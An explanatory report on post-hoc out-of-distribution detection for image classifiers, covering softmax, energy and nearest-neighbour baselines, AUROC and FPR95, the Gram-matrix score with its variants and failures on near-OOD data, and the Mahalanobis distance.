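# Out-of-distribution scores from Gram matrices and relative Mahalanobis distance

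## What an out-of-distribution score does and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that lie outside what a machine-learning model has learned to handle. This is necessary because a classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them is correct. For example, a network that has learned to tell ten kinds of animal and vehicle apart will also give one of those ten labels to a photograph of a house number. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the training classes.

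An out-of-distribution detector supplements the classifier's label with a score that measures how unusual the input is. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the label, asks a person or takes some other precaution. Many of these scores are post-hoc, meaning engineers compute them from a trained network without retraining it. The oldest post-hoc score uses only the network's final probabilities. Later scores, including the Gram-matrix score (Sastry and Oore, 2020) and the relative Mahalanobis distance (Ren et al., 2021), use values from inside the network.

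### From pixels to probabilities

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, the most common design for images until recently, a layer's output is a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to larger shapes. Near the end, the network averages each channel over all positions. The resulting list of numbers, one per channel, is the feature vector of the penultimate layer. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, this list has 512 entries.

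The last layer, the classification layer, turns the feature vector into one number per class by a weighted sum. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 100%. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

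The division also discards the overall level of the logits. If a network with three classes produces logits of 10, 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 99.95%. Subtracting 5 from every logit gives 5, −3 and −4, but the first class still gets 99.95%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A high probability therefore means that one class fits far better than the others, but not necessarily that it fits well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives an airplane. If the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may assign it to one of the two with great confidence.

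Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported this behaviour in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they fed random noise to a classifier for handwritten digits, its predicted class had an average probability of 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. A ReLU network passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. This divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the number of regions is finite, an input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually enters one region and stays there. The gap between the largest logit and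 the rest then grows in proportion to the factor, so the largest probability approaches 100%. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part within a region. Hein and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to ordinary images, whose pixel values have a fixed maximum. It does show that such networks cannot be relied on to become unsure by themselves as inputs move away from the training data.

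Low confidence is an equally poor sign that an input is unfamiliar. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet are markedly less certain about these photographs than about others in the collection, even though all of them are in-distribution. Softmax probabilities measure uncertainty about which label is right, which is different from uncertainty about whether any label is right.

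### Three scores that serve as yardsticks

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that the maximum softmax probability still tends to be somewhat lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, even when both values are high. They proposed it as a baseline score, where a low value marks an input as unusual. Most later papers compare against this baseline.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, works on the logits before softmax discards their overall level:

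E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Higher energy indicates a more unusual input. In the three-class example, the first set of logits has an energy of about −10 and the second an energy of about −5, although their softmax probabilities are identical. Liu and colleagues show the same contrast on two real images. A network trained on photographs of objects gave its predicted class a probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. This happens because the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel.

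The k-nearest-neighbour score measures distance between feature vectors and does not use the logits. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the penultimate feature vector of every training image, scaled to length one. For a new image, they compute the distance from its scaled vector to the k-th closest stored vector and treat the image as unusual if that distance is large. They used k = 50 for a network with ten classes and k = 200 for one with a hundred.

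### Near, far and merely different in style

The difficulty of detection depends on how closely unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it in content and style, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. The standard examples use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, images from CIFAR-100 are near-OOD because they come from the same parent collection and also show single objects, but of other classes. Images from SVHN, which show the digits of house numbers, are far-OOD.

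Covariate shift is a change in an image's style, quality or recording device that leaves its true class the same. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a good classifier should still label it as one. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, follows the usual convention and counts such images as in-distribution. A detector that rejects them therefore makes an error, even though they differ from the training data. A hospital using such a detector would see this error as soon as it switched to a new scanner.

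Researchers distinguish near-OOD from far-OOD sets in different ways. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the field's main shared benchmark, defined near-OOD sets as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as those that also differ obviously in style. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), sorted the sets for CIFAR by content. This seemed unworkable to the researchers for ImageNet, because its thousand classes already cover so much of the visual world, so they measured how well existing detectors did on each set and called the harder sets near and the easier ones far.

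Some collections changed groups as a result. For ImageNet, the nature photographs of iNaturalist were not in the far group in the first version but were in the second. The finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs is therefore partly true by construction on ImageNet, whereas it is a real observation on CIFAR.

The table lists the image sets that recur in this field, with the roles that Zhang and colleagues give them.

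| Set | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour photographs, 10 classes | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format, 100 other classes | ID; near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes | Near-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
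| Places365 | Photographs of scenes | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
| Textures | Close-ups of surface patterns | Far-OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs, 1,000 classes | ID |
| ImageNet-200 | A 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K | ID |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 photographs from 980 further ImageNet categories | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| NINCO | 5,879 photographs, chosen by hand | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
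| iNaturalist | Photographs of living species | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs from the Open Images collection | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| ImageNet-C, -R and -V2 | ImageNet classes with corruptions, in other styles, or in a fresh sample | ID under covariate shift |

An OOD set is valid only if it contains none of the training classes, and collections from the web often contain some. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 before using the two sets as OOD data for CIFAR-10. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, avoided the problem by building a new collection. They photographed more than three million objects, mostly foods such as grains and nuts, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine, one class at a time. For a network trained on some of the foods, other foods are near-OOD, and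 non-food items such as glass and stones are far-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues call a third group, photographs from ImageNet and similar sets, extreme-OOD.

### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Researchers test a score by computing it for ID images that the network did not see in training and for OOD images, then measuring how well it separates the two groups. Papers most often report two measures of this separation.

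AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more unusual score than a random ID input. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of ID inputs that it flags, as the threshold changes. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

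For example, suppose that five ID images have scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, that five OOD images have scores of 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and that higher means more unusual. The OOD image with score 3 scores higher than two ID images, the one with score 6 scores higher than four, and each of the other three scores higher than all five. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. For FPR95, at least 95% of the ID images must be accepted. Accepting four of the five would be only 80%, so all five must be accepted, which puts the threshold at 7. Two of the five OOD images, with scores 3 and 6, fall below it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

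If one ID image is unusual and scores 9.5 instead of 7, the AUROC falls moderately, to 19 wins out of 25, or 76%. The threshold must rise to 9.5 to still accept that image, which lets four of the five OOD images pass and doubles the FPR95 to 80%. The FPR95 changes more because it depends heavily on the few most unusual ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all thresholds.

FPR95 and AUROC can disagree about which score is better. In Liu and colleagues' test of a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, replacing the softmax score with the energy score improved the FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but lowered the AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. Krumpl and colleagues warn that a score with an AUROC above 90% can still have an unacceptable error rate at the threshold a factory would use. They also report FPR99, which fixes the accepted share of ID inputs at 99%, because throwing away 5% of good product is rarely acceptable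 in a sorting plant.

The softmax baseline can be overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs and still have a high AUROC, which only requires confidence to be usually higher on in-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC for telling the two apart was 90%.

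FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers disagree on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. This choice affects FPR95 but not AUROC, provided that the sign of the score flips along with the labels. If OOD is positive, the threshold must flag 95% of OOD inputs, and the false positives are the ID inputs that are also flagged. In the first toy case, the detector would then have to flag every image with a score of 3 or more, including the ID images with scores 4, 5 and 7, so FPR95 would be 60% instead of 40%.

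The two versions of OpenOOD use different definitions. Yang and colleagues count ID as positive, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) describes a series of papers that cite one another but switch between the definitions without mentioning it. This report counts ID as positive, as do Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Some older papers give the true negative rate (TNR) at a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%, which under this definition is 100% minus the FPR95, or 60% in the toy case.

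### The region that a score counts as normal

These measures show how often a detector fails on a given test set, but not why. To understand why, it helps to picture feature space, where each image is a point whose coordinates are the entries of its feature vector. A score and a threshold divide this space into a part the detector accepts and a part it rejects. We can therefore study any score by asking which region of feature space counts as normal under that score.

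For the maximum softmax probability, the accepted region consists of all points where one logit clearly exceeds the others. Logits are weighted sums of the features, so the gap keeps growing along a direction that favours one class, and a point can lie very far from every training image and still be deep inside the region. The energy score's region is also unbounded, because energy keeps falling as the largest logit rises. The k-nearest-neighbour score accepts only points close to stored training vectors, whatever shape those vectors form. It can miss an OOD image whose features land among them, which is most likely with near-OOD inputs.

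## The Gram-matrix score, step by step

The softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour scores all use values from the end of the network. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2020) proposed a score that uses values from every layer and checks whether they are typical of the predicted class. If a network labels an image as a dog, but the activations in its inner layers are unlike those that dog images produced during training, the image is probably out-of-distribution.

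The score is post-hoc and takes only in-distribution images to set up, unlike the strongest detectors of its time, which researchers tuned on examples of the OOD images they wanted to detect. An earlier preprint, Sastry and Oore (2019), *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, contains the same method and more detailed tests of its parts.

### The Gram matrix of a layer

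For this score, a layer means any stack of channels that the network produces directly after a convolution or an activation function such as ReLU. Let F be the layer's output for one image, written as a table with one row per channel and one column per pixel position. The layer's Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ

where Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped. To get the entry for two channels, multiply their activations at each position and add up the products over all positions. The entry is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places. An entry on the diagonal pairs a channel with itself and measures how strongly that channel responds overall.

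For example, take a layer with two channels and two pixel positions. The first channel has activations of 1 and 2, and the second has 3 and 0, so F = [[1, 2], [3, 0]]. The diagonal entries of G are 1² + 2² = 5 and 3² + 0² = 9. The off-diagonal entry is 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3, and it appears twice because the order of the two channels does not matter:

G = [[5, 3], [3, 9]]

The Gram matrix is symmetric, so a layer with n channels has n(n + 1)/2 different entries. The matrix records which channels were active together, but not where in the image. It therefore summarizes texture well, and programs that repaint one picture in the style of another often use it for this.

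### Higher orders

Summing over positions can hide an unusual pattern of activations. When Sastry and Oore examined OOD images that had escaped detection, they found many tiny activations that added up to ordinary-looking entries. For example, a channel with an activation of 0.1 at each of 100 positions has a diagonal entry of 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same as a channel with a single activation of 1 and zeros everywhere else.

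To separate such cases, they also compute Gram matrices of higher order. The Gram matrix of order p is

G⁽ᵖ⁾ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

Raising each activation to a power gives strong activations more weight, and taking the root of each entry of the product returns the entries to a comparable scale. At order 2, the channel with 100 weak activations has a diagonal entry of √(100 × 0.1⁴) = 0.1, while the channel with one strong activation still has an entry of 1.

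In the toy layer, squaring the activations gives [[1, 4], [9, 0]]. Multiplying this table by its transpose gives entries of 1 + 16 = 17, 9 and 81, and their square roots form the order-2 matrix:

G⁽²⁾ = [[4.12, 3], [3, 9]]

Only the first entry changes, from 5 to 4.12, because it is the only one that sums more than one nonzero product. At order 10 it is almost exactly 4, the square of the channel's strongest activation. As p grows, each entry approaches its largest product at any single position.

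Sastry and Oore use every order from 1 to 10. Higher powers risk overflow, where numbers become too large for the computer's format. A diagonal entry of order 10 contains each activation to the 20th power. The largest activation in their CIFAR-10 network was about 6.5, which is safe in the common 32-bit format, where activations overflow above about 84. In the 16-bit format, the limit is only about 1.7. The developers of scio, a software library that includes the score, ran into this problem. Their code ignores overflowed entries, so an image whose entries all overflow gets a total of zero and counts as perfectly normal. The only remedies they found were using lower orders and setting the ranges differently.

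### From ranges to a score

To prepare the detector, run all training images through the network and group them by predicted class, even where the prediction is wrong. For every class, layer, order and entry, store the smallest and the largest value that occurs in the group. A new image then goes through these steps:

1. Run the image through the network, keeping the predicted class and the output of every layer.
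2. Compute each layer's Gram matrices of orders 1 to 10.
3. Compare every entry v with the range for the predicted class. The deviation is 0 inside the range, (min − v)/|min| below it and (v − max)/|max| above it.
4. Add up the deviations over all entries and orders of a layer to get the layer deviation δₗ.
5. Divide each layer deviation by its mean over a validation set of ID images, and add up the results to get the total deviation:

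   Δ = Σₗ δₗ / E[δₗ]

6. Flag the image as OOD if Δ exceeds a threshold. Sastry and Oore set it so that 95% of ID test images fall below it.

Suppose the off-diagonal entry of the toy layer ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 over the training images of the predicted class, and the test image's diagonal entries lie within their ranges. With order 1 only, the off-diagonal entry of 3 exceeds its upper limit by 0.5, which gives a deviation of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. If the layer's mean deviation on in-distribution validation images is 0.05, the layer contributes 0.2/0.05 = 4 to the total.

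Step 5 is necessary because raw deviations are not comparable across layers. They depend on how many channels a layer has, how many positions each channel covers and what the layer responds to. After the division, every layer contributes 1 on average for familiar images. Sastry and Oore computed the means on a random tenth of the images not used for training, and repeated each experiment ten times to average out the effect of the random selection.

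Step 3 also divides by the limit, which fails if the limit is zero. A limit is zero, for instance, when two channels are never active together for a class. The Vector Institute's released code for the method adds 0.000001 to each limit before dividing. With a limit of zero, an entry of 0.01 then produces a deviation of about 10,000, so a single pair of channels can outweigh everything else in its layer.

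### The row-sum shortcut

The last layers of ResNet-34 have 512 channels, so each Gram matrix there has 131,328 distinct entries. The detector would have to store a lower and an upper limit for each entry, in every class and at every order. Sastry and Oore avoid this by summing each row of the matrix and storing ranges only for the row sums. Each of these layers then has 512 values per order, and the computation needed to find deviations grows in proportion to the number of channels instead of its square.

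The shortcut loses some information. The row sums of the toy matrix are 8 and 12. If the first row sum ranged from 6 to 8.2 in training, the toy image passes this check, even though its off-diagonal entry lies outside its training range. Sastry and Oore found that the loss was small in practice, with differences of less than 0.5%, and used row sums for all their main results.

### One box per predicted class

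For each predicted class, the stored limits define the region that the score counts as normal. Ranges for two values form a rectangle, and ranges for thousands of values form a high-dimensional box with sides parallel to the axes. This box is bounded in every direction, unlike the regions of the softmax and energy scores.

Every point within the box gets a deviation of zero. Joia Neto, Pacheco and Luvizon (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Sound Events Classifiers Using Gram Matrix Feature-Wise Correlations*, describe this as assuming that values are spread uniformly between their limits. The assumption is crude when values depend on each other. Suppose two row sums always rise and fall together, from 1 and 1 to 9 and 9. An image with row sums of 1 and 9 lies in a corner of the box, so its deviation is zero, although no training image came close to that combination.

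The limits also have the drawback that they can only widen as training data is added. Each new image either falls within them or pushes one of them outward. If a class has n training images, the value for another image of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values, so the chance that it falls outside the limits is 2/(n + 1). For CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, this is about 0.04%.

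The effect of such a small chance depends on how many values the detector monitors. The Vector Institute's code records six outputs in each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-34, which gives about 227,000 row sums over the ten orders. A familiar image should break about 90 limits, which is enough for a graded score. The true number is probably higher, because networks fit their training images more closely than new ones. With 200 monitored values, the expected number of broken limits is 0.08, so most familiar images score exactly zero.

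Many OOD images also stay within the ranges and score zero, so the score can't separate them from in-distribution images that score zero. DEEL's *Gram method*, a notebook from a research group that maintains a library of detectors, describes this problem and points out that using fewer training images could shrink the ranges, but that a sound method should improve with more data.

A single outlier has a similar effect. If one damaged or mislabelled training image has an off-diagonal entry of 6, the upper limit in the toy example rises from 2.5 to 6, and the toy image's deviation falls from 0.2 to zero. The developers of scio note that a few extreme training images can also stretch the ranges so far that no validation image deviates at all, and step 5 then divides by a mean of zero.

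DEEL therefore replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles. A chosen share q of the training values fall below the lower limit, and the same share lie above the upper limit. With q = 1%, about 2% of familiar values lie outside the range, however large the training set is. More data makes the limits more precise instead of pushing them outward, and one outlier barely moves them. The change improved results in DEEL's own experiments. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the quantile version with q = 1% reached an AUROC of 99.0% against SVHN. But it did not solve harder problems. For a small network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, it reached only 63.7% against the digits 5 to 9, with q = 20%.

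### The original tests

Sastry and Oore tested the score on ResNet-34 and DenseNet networks, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The OOD sets included Tiny ImageNet and two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN.

They compared the score with the softmax baseline, ODIN and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the softmax probability. Both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector had an advantage because their settings were chosen using a sample of the same OOD set used for testing. Even so, judged by FPR95, the Gram-matrix score was the best of the four in 22 of 32 far-OOD pairings, on a par with the best in 7 and second in 3. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the ResNet pairings.

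| Trained on | OOD set | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 91.0 | 94.1 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 91.9 | 91.2 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 75.8 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 99.2 |
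| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 75.5 | 82.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 67.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 99.3 | 97.3 |

The score also worked on networks without convolutions, where each unit acts as a channel with a single position. Sastry and Oore tested it on a network with one layer of 300 units trained on MNIST. Its AUROC against handwritten Japanese characters was 99.7%, compared with 74.0% for softmax.

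These successes need some qualification. Sastry and Oore counted Tiny ImageNet as far-OOD for the CIFAR networks, whereas OpenOOD counts it as near-OOD. The two forms of LSUN also give quite different results, although they come from the same photographs. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had an FPR95 of 3.4% on photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, but 35.2% on small pieces cut from them. Some of the apparent success on the shrunken images probably comes from resizing artefacts rather than the images' content.

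Later benchmark results are much lower. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 58.7% for near-OOD sets and 71.7% for far-OOD sets. But such figures may not reflect the published procedure. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gram*, which partly derives from OpenOOD's code, pools all channels of a layer into one range, compares the sum over channels with that range, and omits the layer normalisation.

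### Why near-OOD images get through

When the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on CIFAR-100 images, the score's AUROC was 79.0%, against 86.4% for the softmax baseline. The score was also below the baseline in the other three near-OOD pairings. The largest gap was for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, at 72.0% against 89.3%. Sastry and Oore reported this failure and described the score as a detector for far-OOD images.

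Their tests of individual parts help to explain it. In the first, they built detectors from one block of layers at a time. Early blocks were generally much more informative than late ones, especially for networks trained on CIFAR-100. A house number or a shrunken scene differs from the training images in edges, colours and fine texture, which the early layers pick up. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are alike in these respects, so the early layers do little to distinguish them.

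The layer normalisation makes this worse by giving every layer the same average weight, including early layers that contribute mostly noise when the OOD images are close to the training data. The preprint by Sastry and Oore reports results without this normalisation and compares the min/max ranges with a second measure, (v − mean)²/variance, which grows as a value moves away from its class average. In the table, the FPR95 is averaged over 24 far-OOD pairings, and the AUROC is for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100.

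| Deviation measured from | Layers normalised | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | Yes | 4.3% | 79.0% |
| Minimum and maximum | No | 9.6% | 84.2% |
| Mean and variance | Yes | 10.1% | 76.1% |
| Mean and variance | No | 16.7% | 79.2% |

Dropping the normalisation raises the near-OOD AUROC from 79.0% to 84.2%. A likely reason is that layers with large raw deviations then dominate the total. In a ResNet these may well be the late layers, which have up to eight times as many channels as the early ones. Sastry and Oore did not test this explanation directly. The effect also depends on the network. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 67.8% to 75.5%, but for the two DenseNets it rose by about one point or less.

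The change that brought this improvement also raised the FPR95 against resized LSUN images from 3.0% to 37.6% for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Even 84.2% is below the softmax baseline, so the layer weighting cannot be the whole explanation.

Higher orders also help more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones. They improved detection in 24 of 28 pairings, and the benefit levelled off after about order 4. But they lowered the detection rate in both tests of CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100. Sastry and Oore could not explain these exceptions.

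The min/max ranges may be another cause, because they ignore where a value lies within the range. Measuring from the mean instead gave a higher AUROC in three of the four near-OOD pairings. It also helped networks trained on SVHN detect CIFAR-10 images, lowering the FPR95 from 14.5% to 5.1% for the ResNet and from 19.8% to 5.8% for the DenseNet. But it did worse in most far-OOD pairings. Gram-matrix entries do not follow a bell curve, so a measure that assumes one also penalises many familiar images.

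Sastry and Oore doubt that the score struggles with near-OOD images simply because Gram matrices describe style and these images share the training data's style. First, style transfer works well with VGG networks and poorly with ResNets and DenseNets, yet the score detects slightly better with ResNets and DenseNets. Second, images with similar textures have similar order-1 matrices in early layers, but their higher-order matrices can still differ. Third, the score uses all layers, not just those that style transfer relies on. They suspect that the problem is how the score measures deviations, and that Gram matrices contain more information than the score extracts using ranges.

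Two results support this suspicion. Joia Neto and colleagues turned the score into a classifier for sound recordings. They computed the total deviation from each class's ranges and chose the class with the smallest total, using only layers where the deviations separated the classes well. Average accuracy across four networks rose from 92.0% to 93.3% on one dataset. The deviations can therefore distinguish one class from another when suitable layers are used.

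The other result concerns Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for a large collection of unrelated images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, Sastry and Oore measured an AUROC against CIFAR-100 of 94.8% with the softmax score but only 80.1% with the Gram-matrix score. The network clearly responded differently to the unfamiliar classes, but the ranges missed most of the difference. Combining the two scores gave 93.9%, and on several far-OOD sets the combination was better than either score alone.

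### Lighter and tighter boxes

Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*, proposed a faster variant called Gram-OOD\*. It uses only the outputs of activation functions and only Gram matrices of order 1. For each image and layer, it rescales the row sums g so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

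g̃ = (g − min g) / (max g − min g)

Row sums of 8, 12 and 10, for example, become 0, 1 and 0.5. The rescaling puts all layers on one scale before the detector records any ranges. It also removes the overall strength of a layer's response. If every activation doubles, every row sum quadruples, but the rescaled values stay the same. The remaining steps are the same as before.

Pacheco and colleagues tested the variant on four networks that classify photographs of skin lesions, using six OOD sets for each. Gram-OOD\* had a lower FPR95 than the original score in 16 of the 24 pairings, a higher one in 5 and the same in 3. In a more realistic test, the detectors had to find lesions of kinds absent from the training classes. The AUROC was between 69.3% and 70.2% for Gram-OOD\*, between 66.9% and 70.4% for the original score and between 52.3% and 56.1% for the Mahalanobis detector. The lighter version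 is thus a practical improvement, but it is still weak on near-OOD images.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the boxes but replaces the Gram matrices with three simpler values per channel: the share of positions with positive activation, the lowest activation and the highest activation. It also adds the penultimate feature vector and scales each group of values, except the shares, to length one.

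They also fit several boxes to each class instead of one. A clustering algorithm first divides the training images of a class into groups in which the same channels are active to a similar extent, and each group gets its own box. The number of groups is the square root of the number of images in the class, or about 70 for CIFAR-10 and 22 for CIFAR-100. Using several boxes addresses the problem of empty corners. If two values rise and fall together from 1 to 9, a row of small boxes along the diagonal covers the training images and leaves out the combination of 1 and 9.

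The basic score counts how many of a new image's values lie outside each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count. A second version adds up those values' distances to the box's limits instead of counting them. Either version can also cover uncertain predictions by computing the score for every class and averaging the scores, weighted by the softmax probabilities.

Yahiaoui and colleagues varied the number of layers, which tests the explanation based on early layers. The table shows the AUROC of the counting score for ResNet-18 on OpenOOD's test sets.

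| Features monitored | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 90.0% | 92.5% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| With last 2 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 94.5% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| With last 4 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 95.5% | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Adding earlier layers improves far-OOD detection on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It barely changes near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 and worsens it on CIFAR-100. Since no Gram matrices are involved, these results must come from the layers themselves. Yahiaoui and colleagues' explanation, that near-OOD images share their small-scale patterns with the training data, also fits the earlier results.

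With two convolutional layers, the counting score beats the softmax baseline on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 (90.7% against 88.0%) but not for CIFAR-100 (77.5% against 80.3%). Weighting by the softmax probabilities raises the CIFAR-100 figure to 80.0%. The weighting helps more on ImageNet-1K, where many classes are easy to confuse. The near-OOD AUROC rises from 75.5% to 78.6%, compared with 76.0% for the softmax baseline, and the far-OOD AUROC rises from 91.8% to 95.1%, compared with 85.2% for the baseline.

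Smaller boxes fit the data more tightly, but each is computed from fewer images. Using more groups per class improved detection on CIFAR-10. It slightly reduced near-OOD performance on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, because the minimum and maximum of a small group depend heavily on which images it contains.

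## The Mahalanobis distance and why it misses near-OOD inputs

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the average of a class, in units of the spread in each direction. It follows values that rise and fall together by using a single tilted ellipsoid instead of splitting the class into many small boxes. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) turned this distance into an OOD score for trained classifiers.

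### From class means to a score

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class k to get its mean μₖ.
2. Subtract from every training vector zᵢ the mean mᵢ of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all N differences:

   C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − mᵢ)(zᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ

3. For a new image with feature vector z, compute the squared distance to every class mean:

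   MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

4. Take the smallest of these distances as the score. A large value marks the image as unusual.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how strongly two features vary together. Suppose a network has only two features and C = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], so the features tend to rise and fall together. One image differs from the nearest class mean by (3, 3) and another by (3, −3). Both lie about 4.2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, and an axis-aligned box centred on the mean would contain both or neither. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 for the first image and 18 for the second, because the second image's features differ from the mean in opposite directions, which is unusual under this covariance.

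### One covariance matrix for all classes

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for sharing the covariance matrix. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, with mean μₖ and covariance C. The probability of class k given z is then proportional to βₖ exp(−½ MDₖ(z)), where βₖ is the share of images that belong to the class. Multiplying out the distance gives

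MDₖ(z) = zᵀC⁻¹z − 2μₖᵀC⁻¹z + μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%. Each class is left with a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the probabilities are the softmax of these sums, as in the network's own classification layer. If every class had its own covariance, the first term would differ between classes and would not cancel, so the probabilities would no longer have this form.

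Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax layer can also be used on features with quite different distributions. Lee and colleagues found indirect support for the Gaussian assumption on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where assigning test images to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

The Mahalanobis distance depends on the cancelled term, but the softmax probabilities do not. A feature vector can therefore move much farther from all the class means without changing any class probability.

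Sharing a covariance matrix across classes also has a practical reason. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the 512 features, so a matrix computed from one class has no inverse, and step 3 would fail. Pooling the classes gives 50,000 images for estimating the 131,328 distinct entries of a single matrix.

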